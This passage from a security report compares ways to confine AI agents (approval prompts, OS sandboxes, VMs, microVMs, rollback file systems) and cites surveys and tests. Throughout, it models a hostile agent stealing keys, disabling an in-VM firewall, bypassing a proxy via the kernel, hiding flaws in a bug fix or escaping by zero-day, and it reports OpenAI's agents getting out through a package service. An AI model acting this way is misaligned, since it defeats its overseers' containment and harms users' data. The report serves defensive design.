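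Zhong and colleagues found some independent support for this when they gave several coding agents 112 simple file tasks and counted how often each needed the user. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox by default, never interrupted the user for tasks inside the project folder, while Claude Code, which asked about most commands, averaged 0.8 interruptions per task. Outside the folder, Codex averaged 0.8 and Claude Code 1.1. The comparison is rough because the two agents use different models, but the difference was larger inside the folder, which fits the explanation. Codex also made more tool calls, 1.8 per task compared with Claude Code's 1.0, because it often tried a command inside the sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside.

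That second run is also a security problem. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox blocked legitimate tests or builds, or failed to protect files inside it. Several products respond to a blocked command by asking whether to run it without the sandbox, and repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off. To reduce these prompts, operators have to set the sandbox's limits to suit the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent's access limited only if the sandbox is correctly configured, whereas "always allow" rules widen that access without the user noticing.

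A prompt also can't protect the user from anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

### Moving Claude Cowork partly out of its virtual machine

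Anthropic's three main agent products have different boundaries because their users can judge different things. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on a server, with no access to the user's own files. This limits both the damage it can do and the work it can take on. Claude Code works on the user's computer and can ask the developer to approve a command. Claude Cowork also works on the user's computer, but its users are mostly office workers who can't be expected to understand shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval.

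The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine (VM), including the agent loop, which is the software that sends text to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The VM could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. Login credentials stayed in the host's password store. No program outside the VM was authorized to run commands without it, so neither a persuasive injected instruction nor a tired user could create an exception.

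Cowork originally ran both the agent loop and code execution inside a VM. If the VM failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution in the VM, so Claude can still answer when the VM crashes.

The company also moved local MCP servers to the host. These are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the VM they were hard to audit, and VM updates tended to break them. Some couldn't work there because they needed a database or another program on the user's computer. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

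According to Anthropic, these changes to the agent loop had minimal effect on security, because the VM still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs. That is a good argument about shell commands, a hostile agent's most flexible tool. But the VM no longer contains the whole agent. A local MCP server runs on the host, so the VM won't stop a hostile agent from doing whatever the server's tools permit. A flaw in the agent loop would also expose more than it did before. An administrator who relies on the VM should therefore count every local server as part of the blast radius.

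Isolation also limits what companies can monitor. Many of them install endpoint detection software, which watches programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software treats Cowork's VM as a single program and can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. In Schwartau's terms, the VM increases the protection time P but may also increase the detection time D. Collecting logs once a day can delay detection by up to 24 hours, which is long enough for an agent to finish most kinds of theft.

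### What an approved address permits

The Cowork upload described earlier succeeded because the address that serves the model also lets any customer store files. Anthropic therefore describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function the agent can reach at the listed address.

The coding agent's allowlist has the same problem. A package registry may accept both uploads and downloads. A website that hosts source code also lets visitors post comments and create new projects, either of which can expose the developer's code to strangers. The developer should therefore allow only the functions the task requires, such as "download a package", and block everything else at the same address.

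The proxy that now checks that Cowork's requests carry the session's own credential also blocks requests that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere. The company put the proxy inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy protects an honest agent that a malicious file has misled. A hostile agent that took over the VM's kernel could probably bypass it, so the check should run outside the VM to guard against such an agent, which is where Airlock puts it.

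### Why developers leave their agents unconfined

Prasakis designed SideKernel to contain a hostile agent within the host and network boundaries described earlier, while causing users less trouble than other sandboxes do. In his informal survey, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 never had.

Of the 35 agent users who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The 33 current and former sandbox users most often complained about setting everything up again and about network connections (eight each), followed by sharing files with the host (seven). Only four called their sandbox slow. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common among developers in general. The complaints still help show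 which parts of using a sandbox take effort.

SideKernel starts a microVM when the user types one command in a project folder. The microVM starts with that folder available and Claude Code installed. A program on the host adds the login credentials to Claude Code's requests, so the credentials stay out of the microVM. The user can paste text and images into a session and save installed packages for the next one.

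A hostile agent can exploit each convenience. It can destroy anything in the shared folder. SideKernel automatically makes the sandbox's network services available on the host, so the agent can also offer the user a malicious one. Saved packages could carry something harmful into later sessions, which would undo part of the benefit of a fresh environment.

The network boundary is less developed. The user can leave the internet open or block everything except Anthropic's address, but can't yet approve other addresses individually. To download a single package, the user has to open the whole internet to the agent.

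Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products using 23 tests, each checking for a feature related to his respondents' complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru passed 12. He developed one of the competitors and chose the tests himself, although he fixed the criteria in advance and recorded where a feature was awkward to use. The tests measured compatibility with a developer's habits, so the only evidence on speed is the four complaints about slowness. SideKernel runs Linux on a Mac and can't test native Mac applications. Nobody has formally reviewed its security.

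*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* argues that agents should be secure by default because stricter settings require expert knowledge. The survey supports this, since the 21 people who had never thought of using a sandbox won't configure one, even if it is made easier to use.

### One bug fix under three arrangements

Suppose the coding agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, and the fix needs a new package. It edits three files, installs the package and runs the tests four times. The table compares three ways to confine the agent. The interruption counts are illustrative, not measured.

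| Arrangement | Interruptions | What completes | What a hostile agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Eight prompts | Everything the user approves | Anything the developer's account can reach, after one mistaken approval |
| Operating-system sandbox | One prompt for the registry, perhaps another for files outside the folder | The fix, unless the sandbox blocks the installation or the tests | The project, and any readable secrets it can send to an open address |
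| MicroVM with a package mirror and outside credentials | None during the work, then one review | The fix, if the tools run on Linux and the mirror has the package | Its copy of the project, the secrecy of the source code, and whatever the reviewer misses |

When a developer must approve each action, the prompt to install the package is the most dangerous of the eight. The developer sees the package's name, but installing it may run a stranger's code with all of the developer's permissions. That code can then read the developer's keys without another prompt. A careful developer could look up the package first, but may not after approving several harmless edits.

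The operating-system sandbox removes most permission prompts because edits and tests stay inside the project folder. Installing packages still requires a network connection to the registry, and the package manager may also need to write to a shared directory outside the folder. Claude Code's default settings let commands read files outside the project, so a hostile agent could find a key and send it out if the sandbox allows connections to any address that accepts data. The developer can prevent this by blocking those reads. The agent can still delete or sabotage the project, and a flaw in the shared kernel could let it escape the sandbox.

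*Tracekit Box* is a concrete model for the microVM. Its microVM has no network card, and every connection goes through a program on the host that allows only listed addresses. The agent works on a copy of the project that leaves out the Git history and any files that usually hold credentials. When the agent finishes, the host receives its changes as a patch (a list of edits) and checks them file by file before changing the original. In the developer's own test, the whole run took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM, so speed is unlikely to put many people off.

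The package mirror should be the offline kind described earlier, stocked by staff. *Tracekit Box* warns that a server which fetches packages on request can pass the agent's data to the outside, and OpenAI's agents got out through such a service. If the date package is missing, the agent has to wait, solve the problem another way or ask for an exception. Tracekit Box holds a connection to an unlisted address for up to two minutes while someone decides, and accepts at most 30 such requests a minute. That limit protects the host from a flood of requests, but no person could judge 30 a minute, so the operator should stop an agent that comes close to it.

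The microVM contains the most damage with the fewest interruptions, provided that someone maintains the mirror. A hostile agent can still put source code in its messages to the model provider, and it might escape through a zero-day. It can also hide a flaw in the bug fix, as it can in all three arrangements. The single review at the end is meant to catch such a flaw, and developers may have more patience for it if they haven't just answered eight prompts.

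### Methods that preserve usefulness

The most effective method is to give the agent freedom inside a boundary that doesn't depend on its cooperation. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, which makes the agent administrator of a replaceable virtual machine (VM), normally one per project. The agent can then install a compiler or repair a broken system without asking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of respondents said they would never grant an agent administrator rights, but 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Both answers are reasonable, since administrator rights in a disposable VM don't give the agent control of the host.

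An agent with those rights can also remove any restriction inside the VM. KVM-Agent leaves the internet open by default and blocks access to local devices with a firewall in the VM, but a hostile agent could switch that firewall off. Nagashima explains that limits meant to survive a takeover must be enforced outside the VM. He recommends the design for research projects where keeping the source code secret isn't a main requirement.

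A sandbox should have few, narrow exits and show approval prompts only for unusual requests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* proposes four tiers of access control. First, the company blocks access to critical files, and users cannot override the block. Second, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, because some contain commands that later run outside the sandbox. Third, specific exceptions cover known needs. Fourth, everything else requires approval each time.

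Removing the wrong prompts can make matters worse. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a policy that asked only about payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, most of them (25 of the 31 percentage points) through actions the policy allowed without asking. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the remaining prompts have to cover the actions that can do serious harm.

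Sources disagree about how long an approval should last. NVIDIA wants a new decision for every action that would otherwise break the isolation, while Zhong and colleagues let users permanently approve access to a file or folder to avoid repeated prompts. I think the answer depends on what the permission lets an agent send out. Lasting permission to read public documentation risks little, but lasting permission to contact an address that accepts data lets a hostile agent use it at any time, so the developer should limit what can be sent there or approve each use.

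Giving an agent copies or read-only access protects the original files. Cowork offers folders the agent can only read, folders it can change, and folders where it can change files but not delete them. Blocking deletion prevents some accidents, but an agent that can overwrite a file may still be able to destroy its contents. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access. That preference is reasonable as protection against damage, but read-only access doesn't prevent theft, because an agent that can read a confidential file can also send it out through any channel left open.

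If credentials must enter the sandbox, they should allow only what the task needs and expire soon. Nagashima recommends giving the agent a token for one project's repositories and keeping the account's password and settings on the host. He also points out that deleting a VM doesn't cancel a token already stolen from it, so the user must revoke the token separately. A spending limit helps only if the provider enforces it and the agent can't change it, whereas an alert reports the bill without stopping the spending. Keeping the credential on the host prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse it in any request that the host allows.

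If an agent's changes can be undone, the agent can work first and the user can review the changes later. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that saves a snapshot after each command and keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. On the same 112 file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%). In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged the project. Claude noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes.

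A hostile agent wouldn't undo its own damage, so only the user's review protects against it. YoloFS doesn't let the agent accept changes on the user's behalf. But the reviewer faces the same difficulty that Claude did in those three tasks, and a long list of changes can be as tiring as a series of prompts. Undoing changes also can't retract a sent message or make the agent forget a secret it has read, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.
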